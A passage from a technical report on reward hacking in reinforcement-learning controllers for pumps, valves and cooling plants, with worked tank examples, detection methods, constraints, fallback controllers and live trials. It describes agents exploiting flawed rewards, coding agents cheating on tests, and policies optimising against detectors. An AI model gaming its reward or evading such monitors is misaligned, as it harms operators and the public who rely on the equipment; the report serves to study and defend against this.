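Their explanation treats each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. In a simplified two-dimensional version, x is the water utility's score for freshness and y is its score for reserve. Neither score can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 3. The intended objective is 2x + y, but the proxy is x + 2y, which overvalues the reserve.

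| Stage | Freshness | Reserve | Proxy | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Highest proxy score | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

At first, the agent can improve both reserve and freshness, so the proxy and the intended objective rise together. Once it reaches the limit, it can gain reserve only by giving up freshness, so the proxy keeps rising while the intended objective falls. In a real problem, the agent meets many such limits as it improves, and each can turn its path in a harmful direction. This is less likely when the proxy and the intended objective point in similar directions. If the utility had valued reserve even slightly more than freshness, the intended objective would have kept rising with the proxy.

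This suggests stopping training before the harmful turn. The designers first estimate the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the intended objective. Training stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (change in policy) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the size of the proxy is √5, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. On the first leg, the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. On the second, it would gain only 1 over a distance of √2, or 0.71 per unit, so training stops at the limit, where the intended objective is highest. If the designers had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 18 degrees, they would have set the threshold at 0.69, and training would have continued past the best point.

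With a correct bound on the angle, the rule prevented the drop in every experiment. However, it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the achievable value of the intended objective, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any objective within the angle could start to fall, even if the intended one would have kept rising. It also requires designers to know roughly how wrong their reward is, which for a pump or valve would mean having a separate way to score the intended objective.

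*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain methods of selecting a language model's output, the true reward has at most one turning point as the method optimises the proxy more strongly. If the same held for controllers, designers could look for a single peak. But the geometry described by Karwowski and colleagues doesn't guarantee one, because a path that meets several limits can turn several times.

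### What carries over to pumps and valves

The experiments on network size covered traffic, medicine, epidemics and a video game. The water and power-grid studies described earlier did not repeat them, and there is no comparable evidence from a live plant. Any argument about whether the effect carries over to water and power systems therefore has to rest on the features they share with the systems tested.

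Using a small network offers limited protection against a misspecified reward. Pan and colleagues selected an acceptable policy for each of several cases as a reference for detecting bad ones. For the merge with average speed as the reward, that policy's network had a single layer of four units. The pandemic agents that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the proxy had two layers of 128 units, and they did far worse than the policy they started from. A network of that size would be ordinary in a pump controller.

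Limiting an agent to a few actions does not help much either. The pandemic agent in the study by Pan and colleagues could only raise, lower or maintain restrictions, and its behaviour still shifted abruptly. Choices multiply over time, so a pump that is either on or off each hour has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible daily schedules. Karwowski and colleagues found that the number of states made no significant difference to the size of the drop, and that environments with more actions had very slightly smaller drops. The angle between the proxy and the intended objective mattered much more.

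Limiting how finely or how often a controller can act may be more useful, as with the hourly decisions in the tank and the Danish ponds. Coarser accelerations in the traffic experiment also gave better results on the intended objective.

A short planning horizon could also prevent some failures. Karwowski and colleagues found smaller drops in agents that discounted the future more heavily, although the effect was weak. *MONA* (2025) tests a training method with a short horizon in a grid world where an agent can earn unintended reward by blocking a camera with boxes. The more boxes it took to block the camera, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning to block it. Designers will not usually know how many steps a failure takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

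A short horizon is a poor safeguard for infrastructure. It would not prevent a controller from rapidly opening and closing a valve, which takes only a couple of steps. It could also stop the controller from filling a tank before the morning peak or emptying a basin before a storm.

Many infrastructure agents may be too poorly trained to reveal flaws in their rewards. Mullapudi and colleagues' three-basin agent, for instance, learned to use only one of its valves effectively. A better agent could improve the service or expose a flaw that the first one missed. A utility that has tested a reward with one agent would therefore need to test it again after enlarging the network, adding sensors or shortening the control interval, even if the formula stays the same.

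*SpecBench* (2026) reports a contrary result for language models. It compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between the two was smaller, though it remained even for the strongest. Greater capability helped because stronger models were better at working out the intent behind the written specification. A conventional pump controller receives sensor readings and a reward but no description of their purpose, so it has no similar way to infer that the operators also care about wear or freshness.

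Abrupt shifts may also be more predictable than the traffic results suggest. *SimHack* (2026) describes a way to simulate how reward hacking will develop in a language model before the full training run begins. The simulation captured how the onset shifted when the researchers changed the model's size, the learning rate or the order of the training prompts, and it correctly ranked training set-ups by how soon hacking would start. It is meant to predict onset and compare risks, not to reproduce every detail of training. An equivalent for physical plants would first need examples of reward hacking to learn from, and the water studies have recorded only a few.

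## How designers detect an unintended policy

The easiest check comes before any training. Designers write down a few trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in an episode, and see whether the reward function ranks them as the operators would. Later checks examine the trained policy. The evidence for all these checks comes from published formulas, a small user study and simulators, not from live plants.

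### Scoring trajectories by hand

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. One of them takes two trajectories, A and B, where people agree that A is worse, and asks whether the returns agree too:

G(A) < G(B)

Researchers compared the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crashing car the higher return. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this happens with a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

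The same check works on the tank. Suppose the operators rank four days of pumping as follows. The last column adds the penalty of 10 an hour for each metre the water level is above or below 3 metres.

| Day of pumping | Operators' rank | Original return | Return with level term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two six-hour blocks | 1 | −240 | −420 |
| Twelve one-hour runs | 2 | −240 | −270 |
| First eight hours only, ending at 1 metre | 3 | −160 | −410 |
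| No pumping | 4 | −1,600 | −2,155 |

The original reward ranks the draining day first and gives two pump starts the same score as twelve. Adding the level term moves the draining day below the day with twelve short runs, but it also moves the operators' favourite from a tie for second place to third. A designer could work out these rankings in a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

The level term does not remove the incentive to drain the tank, either. If the pump runs every other hour for 20 hours and then stays off, the level ends at 2 metres and the return is −250, better than the −270 for holding the level all day. The four days in the table would not have revealed this, so the choice of trajectories matters. Knox and colleagues also suggest looking for missing attributes, which are outcomes that people care about but the formula does not measure. For the tank, these would include pump starts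 and the final level, and designers could score a pair of days for each.

Some bad policies are gambles that usually pay off. To test for these, Knox and colleagues take a safe default B, a successful gamble C and a failed gamble A, and solve for the probability of success p at which the reward is indifferent:

G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A)

In driving, the three outcomes are staying parked, arriving and crashing. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

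Draining the tank to 1 metre saves 80 but gambles on the pump continuing to work. If the pump then fails for eight hours, a tank that started the failure at 3 metres falls to 1 metre and incurs no penalty. The drained tank spends all eight hours below 1 metre, which incurs a penalty of 800, and customers have no water for the last four. Draining therefore gains 80 if the pump works and loses 720 if it fails. Its expected return is higher whenever the chance of failure is below 10%, though few utilities would accept such odds to save 80 kilowatt-hours.

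Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the ranking check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the human and reward rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number tied only in the reward ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the human ranking. The score runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for full agreement.

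For the original tank reward, three pairs agree, two disagree and one is tied, so σ is 1/√30, or about 0.18. With the level term, four pairs agree and two disagree, so σ rises to 0.33, even though the new term favours the schedule that wears out the pump. Designers therefore need to check the individual pairs as well as σ.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by asking 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for a small grid world. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they had only the formulas and 93% of the time when they had the coefficient. In that grid world, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200, so the human ranking need not be long. But the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own performance measure. A real operator's ranking may be inconsistent or incomplete, and the study did not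 count the time it takes to produce one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning a reward by hand to learning one.

### Replaying the trained policy

Most designers find problems later, by training an agent and watching what it does. Knox reports that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. This risks tuning the reward to one algorithm in one setting. Knox found that rewards that performed best in one training set-up could do worse than others in a different one. A utility that changes its algorithm may therefore bring back a problem it thought it had fixed.

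A replay should plot every level, flow, pump status and valve position, since a plot of the return alone does not show how the agent earned it. Mullapudi and colleagues found valve chatter in their simulated stormwater basin by replaying the highest-scoring episode. That episode is a good place to look for reward hacking because it shows the behaviour the reward formula favours most. A typical episode and the lowest-scoring one are closer to what operators would have to deal with.

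For the tank, a plot of pump status immediately shows twelve starts. Draining appears only in the evening, so the replay should continue into a second day, starting from the system's state at the end of the first.

Knox and colleagues suggest that when a replay looks wrong, designers edit the trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then score both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. The earlier comparison of pulsed and steady outflow from the stormwater basin is a test of this kind.

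Reviewing replays of hundreds of episodes is slow, so designers also need to measure outcomes that the reward leaves out. For a pump, these might be starts per day, final level, lowest reserve and the age of the water. It is safer to choose these measures before seeing the results, and the return should be reported beside them. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers whose rewards included extra terms to guide behaviour, and only three reported the return. Without it, readers could not tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor learning. In the tank example, a return of −160 and a final level of 1 metre together suggest that the reward is the cause.

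Designers need baselines to interpret these numbers. The two-threshold rule, which starts the pump twice a day and ends at 3 metres, gives an engineer a normal range. The uncontrolled system is a useful second baseline. For example, the pre-trained Norfolk agent compared well on flooding with the hand-written rules but not with the uncontrolled ponds.

### New conditions and missing terms

Testing on storms and demands outside the training set mainly checks whether the agent's policy generalizes. A test on mild weather, for example, would have missed the advantage that Mullapudi and colleagues found in long, intense storms. But a policy that starts the pump every other hour will probably do so on hot and cool days alike, and if the reward omits pump starts, it will be high on all of those days. New conditions are more useful for detecting a policy that drains storage, provided that the tests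 include a pump failure or continue past the end of the training episode.

In reward ablation, designers retrain the agent with one reward term removed at a time to see which behaviour disappears. For the tank, removing the level term would end the advantage of frequent starts. Splitting the return into its terms takes less computation and can be done first. Twelve short runs return −270, made up of penalties of 240 for energy and 30 for distance from 3 metres. Two long blocks return −420, with penalties of 240 for energy and 180 for distance.

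Ablation takes a lot of computing. If a reward has three terms, training an agent five times with the full reward and five times without each term takes 20 runs. One run per version would be too few, because Mullapudi and colleagues found that performance was very sensitive to both the neural network's design and the reward. Ablation also cannot find a goal that the designers forgot, since there is no term to remove.

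### Distance from a trusted policy

All these checks need a person to decide what to look for. Pan and colleagues asked whether software could instead flag a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted policy, one that people have already judged acceptable. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has five tasks containing a total of 74 policies, which they trained in their traffic and pandemic simulators using networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its score on the intended objective, and the team left out unclear cases.

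The detector runs the unknown policy in the simulator. At regular intervals it takes the current state and compares P, the probabilities that the unknown policy gives to each action, with Q, the probabilities from the trusted policy in the same state. Pan and colleagues used two measures of the difference. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where M is the average of P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

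KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a list of actions is the sum of P log(P/M). The second is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. If the trusted policy would start a pump with probability 0.9 and the unknown one with probability 0.1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.53 (with logarithms to base 2) and the Hellinger distance is 0.40. Both are 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action.

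The detector then takes the mean or the range of the distances over a whole run as the policy's anomaly score. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
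| Merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task. On the pandemic task, when the detector used the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence, a problematic policy looked closer to the trusted policy than an acceptable one did slightly more than half the time. The range of the Hellinger distance worked well on that task but poorly on one of the merge tasks.

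The samples are also very small. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs, so reversing one pair moves the score by almost five points. Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors reach 0.824 on the first task, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

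Detection would be harder for an operator than for the researchers, because an operator would have no labelled policies for choosing a detector or setting its threshold. The tank example shows how much that choice matters. Here the two-threshold rule is the trusted policy, and the state includes whether the pump is already running. Both policies are fixed rules, so the distance between them in any hour is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't.

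| Schedule | Hours of disagreement | Mean distance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two six-hour blocks | 6 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Twelve one-hour runs | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| First eight hours only, ending at 1 metre | 9 | 0.375 | 1 |

The mean distance detects the twelve short runs, but the range gives them the best possible score because the disagreement never varies. The draining day is only a little further from the rule than the acceptable schedule. A policy that improved on the rule by moving pumping to cheaper hours might disagree with it just as often. An alarm is therefore a reason to replay the hours of disagreement, but it does not show that the policy is bad.

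Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could also use a detector during training to remove unwanted behaviour. They warn that the agent would then be optimising against the detector, so the detector would have to be robust to that optimisation.

### Detectors that watch training

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran six detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 simulated environments, including Atari games, robots and grid worlds. None of the environments was a water or energy system, and three were built to provoke reward hacking. Together, the detectors reached a precision of 78.4% (the share of flagged episodes that involved hacking) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of hacking episodes they flagged).

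Those figures come from 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, who agreed closely. For the other 13,091, the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and calculate accuracy only from the expert labels. The 21.3% hacking rate also comes from the expert-labelled episodes, but it describes this mix of environments and is weak evidence of how often a pump controller would hack its reward.

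A bigger obstacle for a utility is that two of the six detectors require a numerical value for the intended objective. One uses the ratio between that value and the proxy reward, and the other tracks the correlation between them. Removing either detector hurt the results more than removing any of the other four. A utility that could calculate its intended objective in every episode could plot it or train on it instead of using these detectors.

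False alarms would also be a bigger problem where hacking is rare. The published precision, recall and hacking rate imply that the detectors wrongly flag about 6% of normal episodes. If hacking occurred on ten of 1,000 days of pumping, the detectors would catch about eight of those ten days and raise about 60 false alarms.

The study gives the AUROC of the combined detectors as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds would make 750 training runs, so the study's 15,247 episodes would average about 20 per run, yet it reports that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800. The episodes were presumably sampled from longer runs, in which case the hacking rate depends on how the researchers chose the sample. In January 2026, Shihab and colleagues revised the paper under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment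 via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

One of the original detectors could suit pumps well, because it does not need the intended objective. It learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags episodes full of unusual ones. A utility could fit it to records of human operation. In those records the pump usually stays on or off for hours, so "on, off, on" would stand out.

Most newer work on detection studies language models. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of catching coding agents that cheat on programming problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests added little. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes planting known biases in a reward so that researchers can identify the training step at which hacking begins, then using an AI agent to find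 that step from the training logs. The same idea could work for a simulated pump station. Researchers could delete the wear term from a good reward and measure how often reviewers or software notice the result.

### Which checks would catch the two tank policies

| Check | Frequent pump starts | Draining the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking hand-scored days | Yes, if the days differ in starts | Yes, if one day ends low |
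| Replay | Yes, from the pump status | Yes, from the final level or a second day |
| Measures absent from the reward | Only if they include starts | Only if they include the final level or reserve |
| Return compared with the two-threshold rule | No, it is the same or higher | No, it is higher under both rewards |
| New demands | No | Only with a pump failure or a longer run |
| Removing reward terms | Helps to explain it once noticed | Helps to explain it once noticed |
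| Distance from the two-threshold rule | Yes with the mean, no with the range | Doubtful |

Patel and colleagues recognised frequent switching in their simulations from the control settings themselves, which supports putting replay early. But stale water would not stand out in a plot of pump status or tank level. Of the checks in the table, only measuring distance from a trusted policy might flag a goal nobody has named, because an established pumping routine can keep water fresh even if nobody wrote down that goal.

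### Reward Reports

Designers will discover some goals only after a controller is running. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers keep a report on each reinforcement-learning system and update it throughout the system's use. The report would record which kinds of feedback the system uses, which performance measures the designers considered, and why they chose the states, actions and rewards. It would also state the conditions for revising it after deployment. The white paper discusses energy infrastructure as one application and recommends that these reports become part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields.

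Knox and colleagues found that only one of ten papers on autonomous driving fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. They suggest that writing these details down may reveal mistakes, but they don't report a trial showing that it catches bad policies.

For the tank, an entry might record that the reward counts energy and hours with the water level below 1 metre, and that the designers left out pump starts because hourly control limits them to 12 a day. It could also require a review if starts exceed four a day for a week or the midnight level is below 2.5 metres three days running, and before anyone shortens the control interval. The utility would have to log daily starts and the midnight level, and make someone responsible for reading them.

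## Constraints and fallback controllers, with evidence from live cooling plants

When designers know that a goal matters, they can state it as a constraint instead of putting it in the reward, for example as a minimum water level or a maximum number of pump starts. The controller then looks for the highest return among the policies that respect every limit. DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane tested such a controller on two working cooling plants. It saved energy, but the limits were hard to specify.

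### Limits and prices

In symbols, the controller has to

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ τᵢ for every limit i

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of a constrained quantity, such as pump starts per day, and τᵢ is the maximum the designers allow. Other limits, such as a maximum pump speed, apply directly to each action, and software can guarantee them by never issuing a forbidden command. But enforcing a limit on an outcome, such as the water level an hour from now, requires a prediction.

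A penalty is weaker than a constraint because the agent can accept the penalty when doing so increases its total reward. The tank's reward subtracts 20 for an hour of pumping and 100 for an hour below 1 metre. Suppose the designers base the pumping penalty on the cost of electricity instead of the amount used, and a price spike raises the penalty from 20 to 200 an hour. An agent that waits an hour for the price to fall reduces its pumping penalty by 180 and loses 100 for the low level, so it gains 80 by letting the level drop too low. A constraint on the level would prevent this whatever the electricity price.

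Many algorithms enforce a limit through a penalty that adjusts itself. Marchesini and colleagues use this method for power grids. It replaces the constrained problem with

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − τᵢ)

Each λᵢ (lambda) is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on cost i. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current prices and updating the prices:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − τᵢ))

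The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size η (eta) controls how fast the weight changes.

This example uses the version of the tank's reward that subtracts 10 an hour for each metre between the level and 3 metres. The designers add a limit of three pump starts a day and set η to 1. The agent begins with twelve one-hour runs a day. For simplicity, the example assumes that after each change in price the agent finds the best daily schedule with 12 hours of pumping.

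| Round | Price per start | Starts per day | Starts over the limit | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Any penalty between 10 and 30 kilowatt-hours per start gives three starts, but the designers do not need to know that. They only have to decide how many starts a day the pump can tolerate, which is easier for an engineer to judge than how many kilowatt-hours one start is worth.

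The method limits only the average, so a policy with two starts on one day and four on the next also satisfies the limit. The agent breaks the limit while the penalty is still rising, which matters if it is learning on a live plant. The multipliers can also make training harder. In the study by Marchesini and colleagues, an ordinary agent kept the power on for 74% of a month on a simulated grid with 14 substations, while the agent with multipliers failed to control the grid effectively.

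### Filters between the policy and the equipment

A filter, or shield, enforces limits outside the learning algorithm. It checks each action the policy proposes before sending it to the equipment, and replaces any that would break a limit with a permitted one. For the tank, a filter could turn the pump on whenever leaving it off for an hour would let the level fall below 1 metre. This would protect the supply from the first day, even with an untrained policy.

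The filter's rules must be compatible. Suppose a second rule protects the motor by keeping the pump off for two hours after every stop. At 1.25 metres, the level rule lets the policy stop the pump, because one idle hour leaves exactly 1 metre. An hour later, the level rule requires the pump to be on and the motor rule requires it to be off, so no action is allowed. Forbidding a stop below 1.5 metres would prevent the conflict at normal demand, but a hot day would need a wider margin.

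*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for hotel cooling valves. Every five minutes, a learned policy recommends how far to open each valve. The filter limits each change to 10 percentage points and ignores very small changes. A unit automatically loses its learned controller if its measured violation rate reaches 60%. These rules are not learned, so training cannot weaken them.

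A speed limit of 10 points per step still lets a fully open valve close in 50 minutes, so Ali and colleagues also changed the reward so that it gives no credit for using less energy than the target. They explain that with that credit, the controller would earn reward for keeping the valve closed while comfort collapsed.

The hotel controller has not yet controlled any equipment. Since September 2026 it has run in shadow mode on 104 units, logging its recommendations without carrying them out. Its recommendations have already jumped between extremes on one type of unit that the policy had not trained on. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulator for liquid cooling in data centres, similarly proposes building the safeguards in simulation, then testing on hardware, then running in shadow mode before handing over control in phases.

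Fixed rules can also improve an agent's performance. Marchesini and colleagues added a rule that lets the agent act only when at least one power line reaches 95% of its capacity. On the 14-substation grid, this raised the survival of their best agent from 74% to 99% of the month, and that of another from 7% to 86%. On larger grids, none of the agents they tabulated survived more than 29% of the month, even with the rule.

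The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first imitated existing operation and then had its actions corrected before they were applied. This controller had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on extra reward terms. The two differed in both imitation and correction, so the comparison does not show how much the correction contributed.

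### How the live cooling controller chose its actions

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report the two live trials in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In both plants, chillers cool water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. At one of the plants, the controller's 12 settings included water temperatures, pump flow and the number of towers and pumps in use.

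The reward was minus the energy used in each five-minute step. On its own, this reward is highest when the whole plant is off. Comfort, equipment protection and all other requirements therefore depended on 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations, meaning later sensor readings such as water temperature.

The researchers considered penalties for the observation limits but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from people. They also could not guarantee those limits, because future readings depend partly on the weather. They settled for a controller that would respect the limits if its predictions were right, and they tolerated a small amount of violation. At each step it worked as follows:

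1. The software generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every action constraint.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor would reach. The networks had the same design but different starting weights, so their disagreement gave a measure of uncertainty.
3. The software discarded combinations that it predicted would break an observation limit. It added the standard deviation of the ten predictions as a safety margin.
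4. In 95% of steps, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding the standard deviation. In the other 5%, it chose at random among the remaining combinations, favouring those with low or uncertain energy use.

An invented example shows the effect of the margins. The water temperature must not exceed 45°F.

| Combination | Highest temperature | With margin | Power | With margin |
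|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 ± 0.4°F | 44.4°F | 510 ± 10 kW | 520 kW |
| B | 44.7 ± 0.5°F | 45.2°F | 480 ± 10 kW | Rejected |
| C | 44.3 ± 0.3°F | 44.6°F | 500 ± 30 kW | 530 kW |

The controller normally chooses A. B has the lowest predicted power, but its temperature is too close to the limit. C also has lower predicted power than A, but the networks' predictions differ more for C. When the controller explores, it might try C and learn from the result, but it still cannot try B.

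The researchers retrained the networks every day on the plant's own records because they had no accurate simulator. The networks' 15-minute horizon was too short for some limits, such as one that protected the equipment by preventing a chiller from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The researchers therefore used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers running and the learned model to choose the remaining settings. They did not let the system control the order in which the chillers took turns, because the order has effects that last for weeks.

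### What the trials measured

Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's existing rules ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one plant and 13% less at the other.

Part of the gain came from running the cooling towers harder, which supplied the chillers with colder water and so reduced their power use. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads. When the plant was close to full capacity, there was less to optimise, so trials confined to midsummer might have shown smaller savings. However, engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trials, which made the rules harder to beat.

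The learned controller met the observation limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. Luo and colleagues conclude from this that occupants were as comfortable as before, but the results would not show discomfort from a source that the limits did not cover. The trials were also too short to test each safeguard separately, so it is unclear how much each one mattered.

### Trouble with writing the limits

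Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they could not list every limit in advance. They had never had to express their knowledge that way. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers, combined through nested maximums and minimums.

Sometimes the limits conflicted, which left the software no allowed combination of settings, and engineers had to trace which limits were incompatible. Other limits were so tight that even the existing rules broke them. The researchers found some of these by comparing the two controllers' decisions. The existing rules had taken actions that the learned controller would also have taken if the limits had allowed it. Trane and the researchers then relaxed the limits.

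Sensors caused further trouble because limits apply to sensor readings, which can differ from the water's actual temperature. In some cases a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, which was the one used for the 45°F limit. The learned controller set the chiller to 47°F, and the supply sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction for poor calibration, but if the supply sensor was reading low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed and the controller could not have detected this.

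The prediction model had a less visible fault. The existing rules had used many of the same settings throughout the historical data, so the networks could predict energy use well without using the settings as inputs. A filter built on such a model is useless because, if every candidate action has the same predicted temperature, the filter accepts or rejects them all.

Ordinary measures of prediction error did not reveal this, so the researchers wrote unit tests for the model. Each test changed one setting in a recorded situation and compared the predicted effect with the effect expected from engineers' knowledge and past data. In one set of records, running two chillers instead of one used more energy at a cooling load of 200 tons but less at 800 tons. The average error over a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To pass, the model needed a narrower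 set of inputs for each prediction. The researchers also trained it only on data from the learned controller, although the existing rules had produced about ten times as much data.

### Handing control back

The existing rules remained the default throughout. The plant accepted the learned controller's settings only after an operator flipped a switch, and the building's own control system could still check and modify them. Control returned to the existing rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The researchers and Trane could also disable the learned controller at any time, and Trane had to flip the switch by hand before it could resume.

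This fallback works well for a chiller plant because the existing rules can take over from almost any state the learned controller leaves the plant in. A fallback for the tank would need more care, because the two-threshold rule starts the pump as soon as it takes over at 1 metre but needs four hours of pumping to bring the level back to 2 metres. If the pump has failed, handing control back does not help, and the reserve is already gone. The limit that triggers the handover therefore has to leave enough water in the tank for the fallback to work.

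### Other learned controllers on real plants

Luo and colleagues based their algorithm on one that Google uses to cool its data centres. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, and classes the Trane trials as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment.

The longest record in water treatment comes from Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, Canada. The project there began with a small pilot plant inside the town's treatment works (University of Alberta, *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient*). A researcher says in CIFAR's *Artificial intelligence AI provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water* (2021) that safety and regulatory concerns ruled out developing such algorithms on a real plant.

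By June 2025, the town's main plant was using software from RLCore, a company founded by two of the researchers. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that the software continually adjusts chemical doses and how often the filters are washed, within ranges operators set. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* lists possible reductions of 13% in chemical use and 15% in water wasted in washing the filters.

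Amii, a research institute where both of RLCore's founders are fellows, reports in *From Research to Reality* that the company's software is in three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia. A 2026 RLCore press release quotes an executive at the utility EPCOR, who credits the company with contributing to savings at a wastewater plant. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLCore's chief executive says that operators can always take manual control, partly because they have information the agent lacks, such as that a football game will raise demand. These accounts establish that learned controllers run on real water plants, but they come from the company, its partners and interviews, and do not include the reward or the limits.

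In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built models from a municipal treatment plant's records, without controlling the plant, to help choose training settings before deployment.

The evidence from Anglian Water, a British utility, comes from simulation. In *Revolutionizing Water Management*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a machine-learned model of part of the network and estimated savings of about 4.5% over 2020. The agent's reward covered tank limits, energy cost and the number of setting changes. For use in a product, the software combines the agent's settings with those of an existing method, compares the result with a baseline schedule and recommends the best.

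Reinforcement learning has been field-tested less often in homes than in commercial buildings. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier peer-reviewed field studies of its use for home heating or cooling, totaling 43 days of testing. The longest ran for 30 days in a Swiss demonstration building and cut energy use by 26–32% without reducing comfort.

### The closest live cases to a harmful policy

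None of these accounts describes a live controller that damaged equipment or injured anyone by exploiting its reward. Two live experiments came closest to an unintended policy.

The first was on the Drayton Valley pilot plant. Liu (2022), in *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to set the dose of a coagulant, a chemical that makes small particles clump together so that filters can remove them. The reward penalised cloudy water above the permitted level and subtracted the amount of chemical used:

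R = −114.3 × max(0, turbidity − 0.3) − dose

During the winter of 2021, ice and snow kept the source water clean, and the filtered water met the cloudiness standard without any coagulant. In all five runs, the agent learned to cut the dose to zero, which was the best policy under the reward. Liu also describes it as the best strategy for the season.

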